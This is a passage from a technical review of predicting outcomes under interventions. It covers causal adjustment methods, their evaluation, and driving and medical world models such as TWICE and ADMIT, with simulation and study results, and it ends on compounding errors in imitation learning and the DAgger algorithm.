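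The researchers also developed a doubly robust version, which corrects the first model's estimates before the second model learns from them. In one simulation, the average squared error was 16.6 for ordinary one-stage training, 12.3 for the two-stage method and 11.1 for the doubly robust one. But when they used random forests and there was little confounding, the one-stage method did best, because the extra stage added more error than it removed.

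They then used records of more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which families would be offered services if workers investigated. The models took administrative history as input, while training also accounted for race and the allegations in the call. The estimated squared error fell from 0.290 with one-stage training to 0.249 with two stages and 0.248 with the doubly robust method. This is a substantial improvement if the records contain every reason for the workers' choices. But a caller's tone of voice, for example, could influence a worker without being recorded, which would bias both the models and the estimates of their errors.

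*Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) presents a later method that predicts a range for each outcome instead of a single number, and allows the mix of cases to differ at a new site. The method still requires causal assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

### The counterfactual Gaussian process

Hospital staff treat and measure patients at irregular times, and the timing often depends on how a patient is doing. Schulam and Saria designed the counterfactual Gaussian process for data recorded this way. In their simulation, the model's scores stayed almost unchanged between the first two treatment regimes.

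They treat each patient's record as a marked point process, which is a probability model for events at random times, each with a label. An event here can be a measurement, an action or both. The model multiplies three parts, all of which depend on the patient's history so far:

- The event model gives the rate of events at each time and the chance that an event includes a measurement or an action.
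- The outcome model gives the probability of the measured value. This is the Gaussian process, with added terms for the effects of earlier treatments.
- The action model gives the probability of the chosen treatment.

Training looks for the parameters that make the whole record most probable. For one patient with events at times *t*ⱼ, measured values *y*ⱼ and actions *a*ⱼ, the adjusted log-likelihood is

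Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | tⱼ) + Σⱼ log [λ(tⱼ) · p(aⱼ, kⱼ | tⱼ, yⱼ)] − ∫ λ(s) ds

where *k*ⱼ records what kind of event it was and λ is the rate of events. The first sum fits the measurements. The rest accounts for when staff acted and what they did, and the integral covers the stretches in which nothing happened.

The model represents each measured value as the sum of the patient's underlying curve and the effects of the treatments recorded before it. A user can predict the patient's course without further treatment by adding no new effects, or under a particular treatment plan by adding the effects of that plan.

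This works under three assumptions. The first is consistency. The second is that, at every moment, the timing and choice of actions do not depend on unrecorded information about how the patient would fare. The third is that, given the history, the timing of a measurement carries no extra information about its value. This third assumption fails if a nurse takes blood because a patient suddenly looks worse. If it holds, and the action and event models share no parameters with the outcome model, a developer can fit the outcome model alone, as Schulam and Saria did with their hospital data. The developer then doesn't have to model the doctors, but the result still depends on the assumed shapes of the illness and treatment curves.

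The hospital data came from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive care records. Schulam and Saria selected 428 patients with abnormal levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The patients averaged 34 creatinine measurements each, and the records showed when they received any of three types of dialysis. Schulam and Saria used 300 patients for training, 50 for choosing the model and 78 for testing. They modeled each treatment as having a short-term effect that fades and a long-term effect that builds up.

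On the treatments the patients actually received, the full model's average error was 0.39 over the first 24 hours and 0.62 over the next 24. The errors were 0.07 and 0.09 larger for a similar model without treatment effects, and 0.04 and 0.03 larger for a version that included the treatments but assumed one type of patient instead of three.

The researchers also used the model to predict what would have happened under other treatment plans. For one patient who had improved with roughly daily dialysis, it predicted no further improvement if doctors had stopped dialysis early. For another, who had gone without dialysis for the last 100 hours and had not improved, it predicted an improvement with daily treatment. The records contain only what happened under the real plan, so they cannot confirm these predictions, plausible as they are. Schulam and Saria acknowledge that they could not measure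 the predictions' accuracy without new experimental data from an intensive care unit. The model's small errors on actual treatments do not establish that accuracy either, since the model in the hidden-severity example matched the recorded death rates and still missed the benefit of intensive care.

A fixed list of future treatments is also artificial, because doctors adapt to what they see. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes a later model that replaces the treatment rate under one policy with the rate under another and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The model can then estimate what would happen under a whole policy, provided the old data contain enough cases like those the new policy would produce.

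### Removing the unstable mechanism

The methods so far estimate the outcome of a chosen action. A developer who only wants a prediction that keeps working when habits change can remove the mechanisms that may vary. The estimator that Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed for the aspirin example does this. They call it the surgery estimator because it cuts the arrows that point into a variable in the causal graph.

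Starting from a selection diagram, the algorithm considers a hypothetical experiment that sets each variable with an unstable mechanism to its observed value. For aspirin, statisticians write this as do(aspirin). For every subset of the remaining inputs, the algorithm uses an established procedure to check whether the training data determine the prediction under that experiment. Of the predictions that pass, it keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. If none passes, it reports failure. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if the diagram is correct, every prediction the algorithm returns is stable, and it fails only if no stable prediction of this kind exists.

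For the lung cancer model, the estimator is

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The formula has no term for who gets aspirin. In the earlier example, 2.8% of all patients have lung cancer, but 7% of aspirin users have it at the hospital that gives aspirin mostly to smokers. Suppose that, among aspirin users, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain. For an aspirin user with pain, the surgery estimator gives a risk of about 15% at both hospitals. This is correct at the hospital that prescribes aspirin regardless of smoking. At the first hospital, the true risk is 31%, and an ordinary model trained there would get it right. Stability costs the first hospital a useful clue.

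The algorithm can also show that the data are not good enough. In the pneumonia study, the records had no column for intensive care, so among the recorded variables, nothing lies between the admission policy and the risk of death, and a change in the policy affects that risk directly. No recorded variable is a consequence of death that could help predict it, so the algorithm would return nothing. That is better than a model that looks accurate but in which asthma appears protective.

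In a simulation based on the aspirin graph, ordinary regression had a lower error than the surgery estimator in and near the ten training environments. Regression's error grew quickly as prescribing moved further from those environments, while the surgery estimator's error stayed roughly constant.

The researchers also used 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals to predict demand from the weather. They held out one season at a time and trained on other seasons of the same year. For comparison, they included anchor regression, which protects against changes up to a size the developer chooses. The numbers are average squared errors, so lower is better.

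| Season held out | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

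The surgery estimator did best in three of the eight tests but clearly worse than ordinary regression in two. It also had the largest single error in the table, even though it is meant to limit the worst case. The researchers did not know the true causal graph, and the one they proposed may have been wrong. The changes between seasons may also have been too small to justify discarding so much information.

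### When the correction changes little

The benefit of correcting for treatment can be small, as a prostate cancer study shows. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, September 2026) followed 710 men in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. The aim was to predict the risk that the cancer would spread within five years if nobody had this operation.

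They used the g-formula. They divided the five years into months and modelled each month's risk of metastasis (spread of the cancer) and of death from other causes, given the man's features and whether he had had surgery. They then simulated 7,090 men with the same mix of features, none of whom had surgery. They compared a model trained on these simulated men with an ordinary model, trained on the real cohort without regard to treatment.

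On the simulated men, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.83 and the corrected model 0.84. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 1.07 for the ordinary model and 1.02 for the corrected one. When the researchers sorted the real patients into risk bands, mostly five points wide, the correction moved 11.6% of them to a different band.

The earlier formula for the error of an ordinary model helps explain why so little changed. A large share of the men had surgery, but its estimated effect on metastasis was modest and uncertain. The hazard was 36% lower after surgery, with a confidence interval from 68% lower to 29% higher. Removing surgery raised the share of men with metastasis only from 6.8% to 7.4%. Zugna and colleagues expect a larger difference for treatments with a stronger effect, and cite a study of HIV patients in which models were systematically miscalibrated under other treatment strategies.

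Deaths from other causes also kept the difference small. Surgery was associated with a 61% lower hazard of such deaths, so more of the men simulated without surgery died before their cancer could spread. Prostate surgery is unlikely to prevent so many deaths from other diseases. The researchers suggest that surgeons probably chose healthier men, in ways that the records of age, other illnesses and social deprivation did not fully capture.

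The study does not show that the ordinary model is safe for deciding who needs surgery. Only 48 real patients developed metastasis, and the g-formula generated the data used to test both models. If its assumptions are wrong, the error carries over into the comparison. The reported confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the g-formula itself. The ordinary model underestimated risk in the 408 men who actually did not have surgery, though they may have differed from those who had surgery.

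### Testing predictions of outcomes that nobody observed

Evaluating a prediction under intervention is difficult because some patients in any test set did not follow the intervention that the prediction assumes. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, cite a review that found 13 studies of such predictions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

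Testing the model only on patients who happened to follow the assumed treatment plan can make accurate predictions look wrong. In the two-day example, a model that correctly predicts a 15% risk without treatment would seem to overestimate, because only 8.6% of the patients who stayed untreated died. Keogh and van Geloven instead stop counting a patient's follow-up when the treatment departs from the plan, which they call artificial censoring. They weight the patients who remain by the inverse of their probability of remaining, so that these patients represent everyone. An evaluator can then calculate weighted versions of calibration, the AUC and other measures. The test data must include all the confounders and the dates when treatment started and stopped, even if the model itself does not use them.

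In simulations where the assumptions held, the weighted measures matched the model's true performance, while testing on the subset could make a good model look miscalibrated. When the simulations broke the assumptions, the weighted measures were also biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than measures computed on the subset.

They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years averaged 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, so the choice of assumption matters far more than in the prostate study. Overall calibration was good for both predictions. But the model was much better at ranking people by their risk without a transplant (C-index 0.749) than with one (0.561), a difference that a single overall score would not show.

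Testing on recorded outcomes can also lead a developer to select the wrong model. In one of Boyer and colleagues' simulations, about half of the people received a treatment, and the task was to predict outcomes without it. On the recorded outcomes, the average squared error was 2.9 for an ordinary regression and 5.5 for a weighted one. On the outcomes without treatment, it was 3.6 for the ordinary regression and 1.0 for the weighted one. A developer who chose between them using the recorded outcomes would have picked the ordinary regression and lost the correction that the weighting provided.

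Real data gave a less decisive result. Boyer and colleagues predicted the risk of heart attack and stroke that 4,149 eligible participants in a US study would face without statins. The ordinary model scored slightly higher on the ordinary test, with an AUC of 0.710 against 0.708. The weighted model scored higher on a doubly robust test, 0.751 against 0.740, but each figure had a standard error of 0.023. Three corrected methods of testing should have agreed but gave noticeably different estimates, so at least one of the models they relied on was probably wrong.

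Missing information can bias a weighted test in the same direction as a model trained with weights, so the test can miss the model's error. In the hospital with unrecorded severity, 80 of the 800 non-asthmatics left outside intensive care died. Weighting each patient by 1.25 gives 100 deaths per 1,000, which matches the model's 10% prediction but is below the true rate of 12%.

### What randomised data add

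A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so the doctors' unrecorded impressions cannot influence the choice. The researchers also know the probability of each action and can keep it well above zero. If a trial sent half of 1,000 asthmatics to intensive care, each of the other 500 would have a weight of only 2, and the standard error of their estimated risk would be about 2 percentage points instead of 6.5. But nobody would run this trial, because about 190 of the 1,000 patients would die, compared with 91 under the doctors' usual policy.

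Balcarcel and colleagues consider trial data the ideal basis for models that make predictions under intervention in intensive care, and warn that such models are not always feasible without trial data. But Keogh and van Geloven note that many trials are small and short and exclude many of the patients doctors see. If participants do not stick to their assigned treatment, the developer again has to account for their reasons.

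A compromise is to take the treatment effect from trials and everything else from ordinary records. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, tried this with the records of 4 million people in the UK. Their example is an invented 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model gave her a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 17.7% if she took blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% if she did not, because doctors give the drugs to people at higher risk. When the researchers fixed the drugs' effect at a value from published evidence, her risk became 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without.

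The fixed effect caused a new problem at her next visit. If the drugs had lowered her blood pressure to 120, her predicted risk on treatment was 11.1% instead of 12.8%, because the benefit was counted twice, once for taking the drugs and once for the lower reading. The researchers solved this by always entering her blood pressure from before treatment, which keeps the two risks the same at both visits. That reading was missing for more than a third of the people already on the drugs, so they had to estimate it.

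A borrowed effect has to apply to the patients in question and match the model. An average odds ratio from a trial is generally not the right number for a model that also includes age, diabetes and blood pressure, even if the drug works equally well for everyone. Sperrin and colleagues tested their models mainly by assuming that the borrowed effects were correct. A more elaborate version appeared miscalibrated under Keogh and van Geloven's weighted test, but the weights were so extreme that the effective sample size was a small fraction of the actual one. When they estimated the treatment effects from the records under the same assumptions, the estimates were in the wrong direction. This suggests that even millions of records did not contain all the reasons for treatment. Trial results are useful as a check on such methods. If a method applied to the records cannot reproduce a well-established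 effect, nobody should trust its estimates of effects that no trial has measured.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends on what the records contain and which changes the developer expects. Every method in the table except the surgery estimator is meant to estimate the outcome under a chosen action or policy.

| Method | What it needs | What it protects against | How it fails |
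|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Records of actions and all confounders, and a good model of past decisions | The old policy's selection of who received an action | A few cases with very large weights dominate, or a confounder is missing |
| g-formula | The same records, and a good model of how cases develop | The same selection, including decisions that responded to earlier results | It extrapolates where nobody received the action, or a confounder is missing |
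| Doubly robust estimation | The same records, and at least one good model of the two | A mistake in either model | Both models are wrong, or a confounder is missing |
| Two-stage training for runtime confounding | Training records of confounders that users will lack | Bias from leaving those confounders out of the final model | Training data lack a confounder too, or its distribution differs where people use the model |
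| Counterfactual Gaussian process | Times of all actions and measurements, and realistic curves for illness and treatment | Dependence on treatments given after the prediction | Staff act or measure for unrecorded reasons, or the curves are wrong |
| Surgery estimator | A correct causal graph with the changeable mechanisms marked | Changes of any size in the marked mechanisms | An unmarked mechanism changes, or it discards useful information when little has changed |
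| Trial effects combined with records | An effect that fits the patients and the model's other inputs | Confounding in the estimated effect of treatment | The trial's patients differ, or the model counts a benefit twice |

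## Do models that simulate the future inherit the policy in their data?

A world model predicts how a situation will develop given a candidate action. For example, a driving model can take a camera image and a planned path and generate a video of the next few seconds. A medical model can take a patient's record and a drug order and generate the entries that follow. A user can try several actions and compare the predicted results. This is a larger-scale version of the earlier fix of adding the action as an input, and it can fail for the same reasons. The training data show each action only in the situations where somebody chose it.

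Suppose (the numbers are invented) that drivers pass a parked van 1,000 times, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it 50 times. The drivers brake all 50 times, and another 50 times out of caution. They drive on the other 900 times. A model that takes the car's path over the next few seconds as input has 900 examples of driving on, none with a pedestrian in the road. It will predict that driving on is perfectly safe, although a car that always drove on would have met a pedestrian 5% of the time.

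The error arises because a path several seconds long is a series of decisions, and drivers make the later ones after seeing what happens. *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine. If a model generates several time steps at once, given all the treatments in those steps, the later treatments act as evidence about the patient's condition in the earlier steps. A model can avoid this by generating one step at a time, applying each action before generating the step that follows, as the g-formula does. But a driving model would then have to predict what happens when a car drives on towards a visible pedestrian, and the drivers' records contain no such case.

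There must also be no unmeasured confounder. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) states that, in driving, predicting from a recorded action is equivalent to intervening only if the action carries no information about the world beyond what is in the history given to the model.

### Driving records without crashes

Ordinary driving data contains almost no crashes, because crashes are rare and the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how this affects two existing video models, Vista and GEM.

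The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the car with the camera. Each model received one frame and the car's recorded path, but no information about how other road users would move, and generated a 25-frame video. When the frame came from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Both rates were lower from earlier starting points. A new model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, generated a collision in 86%. People who didn't know which model had produced each video judged whether it showed a collision. Some cases must have been hard to judge, but mistakes are very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

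Vista and GEM most often avoided the collision because the generated car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing or stopping. In another common failure, the gap between the vehicles never closed, because they moved at similar speeds or the video froze or degraded. These two failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In the remaining failures, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded from view. In one scene where a van crossed in front of the car, Vista made the van vanish and GEM brought the car to a stop.

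Models that had absorbed the drivers' policy would probably fail in these ways. In ordinary driving records, a car this close to an obstacle brakes, and if it keeps going, the obstacle has usually moved. But a model that was bad at following paths, or had been trained on little dashcam footage, might fail similarly.

The new model could also have made the opposite error and generated collisions everywhere. On 50 collision-free clips from the same accident collection, it generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, so it was not just reacting to the look of the accident footage. But the 8% is only four clips, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 19%. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from another collection, no model exceeded 1%. Crashes made up 41% of the new model's training examples, far more than on any road, so the share of its videos that end in a collision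 is not a realistic estimate of the probability of a crash.

### What the new model's advantage shows

The models differed in more than the accident videos. The new model's training objective gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that contain other road users, and the model had also trained on other videos from the collection that supplied the test scenes. The researchers trained a version without the extra weight, but used it only to measure how closely generated vehicles and pedestrians followed prescribed paths. The extra weight made them follow the paths more closely, especially the pedestrians. The researchers did not repeat the collision test without the extra weight or train a version without the accident videos, so we don't know how much the weighting and the videos each contributed to the 86%.

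The recorded path may also have revealed the collision. The clips last about four seconds, and each model received four points along the path. In the half-second test, all four points come after the impact. If they show the car stopping abruptly or swerving, a model trained on crashes could learn to associate that movement with a collision, much as a classifier can use a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung.

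The researchers' action-choice tests avoid this problem because the candidate paths did not come from crashes. In six trials, a safety operator drove a van at low speed while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across its route on a cart. The researchers picked ten moments from each trial, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the operator was responding to it. At each moment, each model generated one video of driving on and one of braking. The scoring rule penalized predicted collisions and near misses, and also included progress and comfort. The higher-scoring path was the model's choice, which counted as correct if it matched what the operator did.

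| | Correct before the crossing (drive on) | Correct during the response (brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| New model | 90% | 100% |

All three of the new model's errors were decisions to brake at the last moment before the dummy started to cross. At one moment during a crossing, driving on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's videos, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the new model's. The 60 moments come from only six trials on one route, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate encounters would be.

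A larger test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, in which one of two candidate paths succeeded and the other failed. The chosen paths scored an average of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the new model. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. Since the failed paths all scored below 0.2, the new model must have chosen correctly in roughly four-fifths of the scenes and Vista in about three-fifths, compared with half for choosing at random. This is good evidence that the new model is more useful for comparing actions, whatever the reason. However, it takes about 23 seconds to generate each video, far too slow for a moving car.

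### What would have happened in this episode?

After a crash, investigators may ask whether earlier braking would have prevented it. They know more than the driver did, because the recording also shows what happened next. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers of driving models often confuse this question with the one a driver faces. Let *H* be the history before the decision, *F* the recording after it, *a*′ the alternative action and *Y* the resulting video. The two questions ask for different distributions:

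- predicting from an action: p(Y | H, a′)
- reconstructing the episode: p(Y[a′] | H, F)

If a car emerges from a side street in 20% of similar scenes, a good world model should show it in about 20% of its videos. If a recording shows that the car emerged, a reconstruction of that scene should show it every time. In causal theory, the investigator makes this reconstruction by inferring the state of the world from the whole recording, replacing the action, and then predicting the outcome in that same world.

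On a real road, nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had moved differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA. They ran each of 186 cases three times. The first run produced the recording, in which another vehicle emerged from a side street, cut in or braked. In the second run, their own car sped up, slowed down or stopped, while the other vehicle behaved as before. The third run repeated their car's new motion without the other vehicle's manoeuvre. They then scored each model's prediction for the one second after the change. A score of 0 means the prediction matches the third run, without the manoeuvre, and 1 means it matches the second run, with it.

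| Event | Vista, direct prediction | Vista, with the recording | DrivingWorld, direct prediction | DrivingWorld, with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

To use the recording, the researchers estimated how far away each recorded pixel was, moved the pixels to where they would appear from the car's new position, and used the world model to fill the gaps. Moving the pixels accounted for nearly all of the overall scores, which were still 0.68 and 0.67 without the filling step. The score mostly measures whether a suitable vehicle appears. When the researchers used pixels from a different episode with a similar event, the scores were still 0.62 and 0.64, although the images were much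 further from the correct ones on a separate measure.

The low scores for direct prediction show that such a model, used alone, is unsuitable for investigating a particular crash. They do not make these models bad planning tools, since a driver could not have known that the car would emerge either. The remedy also has a narrow range. Other vehicles in the benchmark follow a script, which is reasonable for about a second, but a real pedestrian might stop if the car slowed down. The recording also shows only what happened in the episode, not the results of actions that drivers never took.

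### Generated patient histories

Models that generate patient histories work much like language models. They treat test results, drug orders and other entries in a health record as a sequence and learn to predict each entry from the ones before it. A user can generate, say, 50 possible futures for a patient and count how many include a death. The futures contain doctors' orders as well as test results, so the estimated risk assumes that doctors will keep treating patients as they did in the training data. To ask about a treatment, the user writes an order into the record and generates what follows.

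In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. They warn that simulating an outcome given an action is different from comparing treatments causally, and that most of the evidence is retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on about 110,000 hospital stays as capable of "simulating disease progression and treatment outcomes". They gave it the tests and treatments from real stays and compared its predicted results with the recorded ones. It was more accurate than general-purpose language models, and its errors built up more slowly over a stay. But this evaluation includes only treatments that the doctors chose. Mu and colleagues call the training "causal", apparently because it keeps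 events in time order, and describe no adjustment for the doctors' reasons for choosing treatments. The model also receives diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. The paper leaves the comparison of alternative treatments to future work.

Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, are more cautious about treatments. They changed the patient's age or a blood test result in the records of 195 hospital admissions for Covid-19. When they raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, the model generated more deaths and fewer prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Doctors would expect both changes, but the second is a prescribing habit that the model learned from the records. The researchers did not simulate other treatments because, they write, that would require "robust causal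 simulation modeling".

Another approach is to simulate the patients too. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses Synthea, a program that generates artificial health records. Synthea prescribes blood-pressure drugs to everyone with high blood pressure, so positivity fails, and the researchers had to generate the same population again without the drugs. Comparing the two versions gives a known effect to test against, without the selection that makes real records misleading.

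Two further models, ADMIT and TWICE, use the g-formula to simulate treatment. Han and colleagues built ADMIT, and Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained TWICE on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts.

| Study | Adjustment for how doctors chose treatment | Test of treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | None described | None |
| Akagi and colleagues | None | None, because they changed age and test results instead |
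| *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* | Unnecessary, because the researchers set the treatment | Simulated patients with known outcomes |
| Han and colleagues | g-formula, assuming no unmeasured confounder | Simulated tumours, and simulated outcomes added to real records |
| Lyu and colleagues | g-formula, with the same assumption | Side effects, an inert drug, opposite treatments and two published trials |

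### Realistic futures with wrong treatment effects

TWICE forecasts well. Across 19 tasks, such as predicting low blood pressure or death, its average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 ordinary supervised models. The futures it generates are also realistic. The events in a patient's actual next 24 hours overlapped with those in a generated future about as much as two generated futures overlapped with each other.

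Lyu and colleagues then added orders for the drugs under study to the records of patients who had just had an abnormal reading or started on a ventilator. They compared the simulated futures with ones in which the model could not generate any of those drugs. After the order, the model simulated usual care, so even these simulations include the doctors' policy for later decisions.

Some results were encouraging. Insulin given for high potassium raised the predicted chance of low blood sugar by 3.1 percentage points, while the other drugs in that comparison raised it by at most 0.6 points. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so this association probably reflects the drug's effect more than the reasons for ordering it. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect any of the predicted readings within hours, changed the predictions by at most 0.6 points, so the model did not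 treat every order as a sign of serious illness.

The results were much worse for the readings that doctors were trying to correct. Insulin raised the predicted chance that potassium would fall below a threshold within four hours by 1.8 points. Potassium chloride also raised it, by 1.3 points, even though it adds potassium. In all four situations where the researchers compared a recommended treatment with an opposite one, the opposite treatment did not worsen the predicted reading. In another situation, norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, lowered the predicted chance of adequate pressure by 1.4 points.

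Lyu and colleagues attribute this to reasons for treatment that are missing from the records. A doctor might give potassium to a patient with a high potassium reading because the blood sample looked damaged and the reading was probably false. The next reading would then be lower whatever the doctor gave. Similarly, doctors start norepinephrine when blood pressure is low and not recovering.

Two standard methods for estimating treatment effects did no better on the same records. A regression with the treatment as an input estimated that insulin lowers the chance of potassium falling below the threshold by 11 percentage points, and that norepinephrine lowers the chance of adequate blood pressure by 14.7 percentage points. Inverse-probability weighting also got the direction wrong, but only 113 stays could be compared and the confidence interval included zero. These results support the researchers'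 view that the problem lies largely in the records and not just in the design of TWICE.

Changes in how often blood sugar is tested may explain part of the errors for blood sugar. After an order for dextrose, a form of sugar, 48% of the generated futures included a blood sugar test within an hour, compared with 35% without any order. The analysis counts only futures with a test, so an order can change the result by changing which futures are included, as happens with selective labels.

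The comparison with published trials was also disappointing. The RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among ventilated Covid-19 patients by 36%. TWICE predicted a 5% reduction, with an interval from 12% fewer to 4% more deaths. In another trial, ROSE, a muscle relaxant had no effect on deaths, and TWICE predicted almost no effect. But no order changed the model's predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 percentage points, so its predictions would probably have matched any trial that found no effect. The simulations also differed from the trials in follow-up and control treatment.

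FlatASCEND, an earlier model cited by Lyu and colleagues, has the same problem as TWICE. It predicted the expected direction for 6 of 10 drug effects, hardly better than guessing, and failed a test with a treatment that should have had no effect.

### Better forecasts can hide weaker effects

Even without confounding, a model can forecast accurately and still get effects wrong. Han and colleagues tested ADMIT on simulated tumours whose size did not influence the dose, so there was no selection to correct. They compared the predicted benefit of a higher dose with the true benefit. They also tried giving the model an estimate of how much drug remained in the body, calculated with either the correct clearance rate or a wrong one.

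| Drug estimate given to the model | Error in tumour size | Predicted benefit as a share of the true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 96% |
| Clearance too fast | 0.56 | 89% |
| Correct clearance | 0.50 | 84% |
| Clearance too slow | 0.48 | 80% |

A developer who chose the version with the best forecasts would have picked the one that most understated the benefit of treatment. The experiment does not show why this happened. On real intensive care records with simulated outcomes added, where treatment did depend on the patient's condition, ADMIT's error in estimating the effect of constant treatment was 0.49, an improvement on the 0.80 from assuming no effect. However, the model's summary of each patient's history could draw on later measurements, which a doctor would not yet have.

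*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) tests whether a model's accuracy depends on the treatment by hiding the treatment, using results from 7,207 registered trials. A model trained on earlier trials predicted the difference in outcome between the treatment group and the comparison group. Most of the trials were randomised, so doctors' reasons for choosing a drug matter little. The model had 21% less error than a simple average when it was given the drug's name, and 30% less when it was not. It had learned which kinds of trial report large differences, and the drug's name only added noise.

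A large language model, Claude Sonnet 5, did use the information. Its error was 20% lower when its input included the drug, and swapping the two groups reversed the direction of its prediction in 86% of cases. However, some of the results may have been in its training data. On trials completed after its training data ended, another language model's error was 1% lower when its input included the drug, with an interval from 10% higher to 12% lower. The test probably understates what the models have learned about drugs, because the rest of a trial's description often hints at the kind of drug involved.

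Even correct predictions of the risk under every treatment don't determine what share of patients a change of treatment would harm. If 20% of patients would die under each of two drugs, switching drugs harms nobody if the same patients would die under both. If entirely different patients would die under each, switching everyone from one drug to the other kills 20% who would have lived and saves another 20%. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows that patient world models can predict identical risks but imply different shares of patients harmed. Assumptions about how the illness develops between treatment and outcome can narrow the range of possible shares. In one of the paper's examples, they lower the maximum from a half to a third. A randomised trial that compares only death rates leaves the same uncertainty, because each patient receives only one of the drugs.

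## What goes wrong when a model that predicts actions starts to take them?

A world model takes a proposed action as input, but other models predict the action itself, such as how a driver will turn the wheel or which word a writer will choose next. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts. The training policy is then the policy of the drivers or writers in the data, and the deployment policy is the model's own. The model's actions also affect what it sees next, so it soon has to predict from inputs it helped produce.

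### Small mistakes that add up

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert, but the model's own actions can cause a covariate shift. Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. If the model lets the car drift a little to one side, the camera shows a view that is rare in the recordings. The model is more likely to steer badly there, which takes the car even further from the situations it learned from.

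Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how fast the damage can grow. Take a task with *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let *J* be the expected total cost. If the model's action differs from the expert's in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets, then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

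The square arises because the model has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps.

This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a yes-or-no sequence from the item before. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item. When it uses its own outputs instead, an error persists until another error cancels it. By the paper's formula, the model then makes about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100 steps. If errors did not compound, it would make 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

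The bound improves if the model is accurate in the situations that it reaches itself. Let ε now be its error rate there, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

If an expert could bring a drifting car back to the middle of the lane within three steps, *u* would be about 3. If the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

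To get this kind of accuracy, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It first trains a model on the expert's recordings. The model then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the model reaches with the action it should have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled situations to the data, trains a new model on all the data, and repeats. The expert can share control in the early rounds so that the data do not fill up with situations that only a very poor model would reach.

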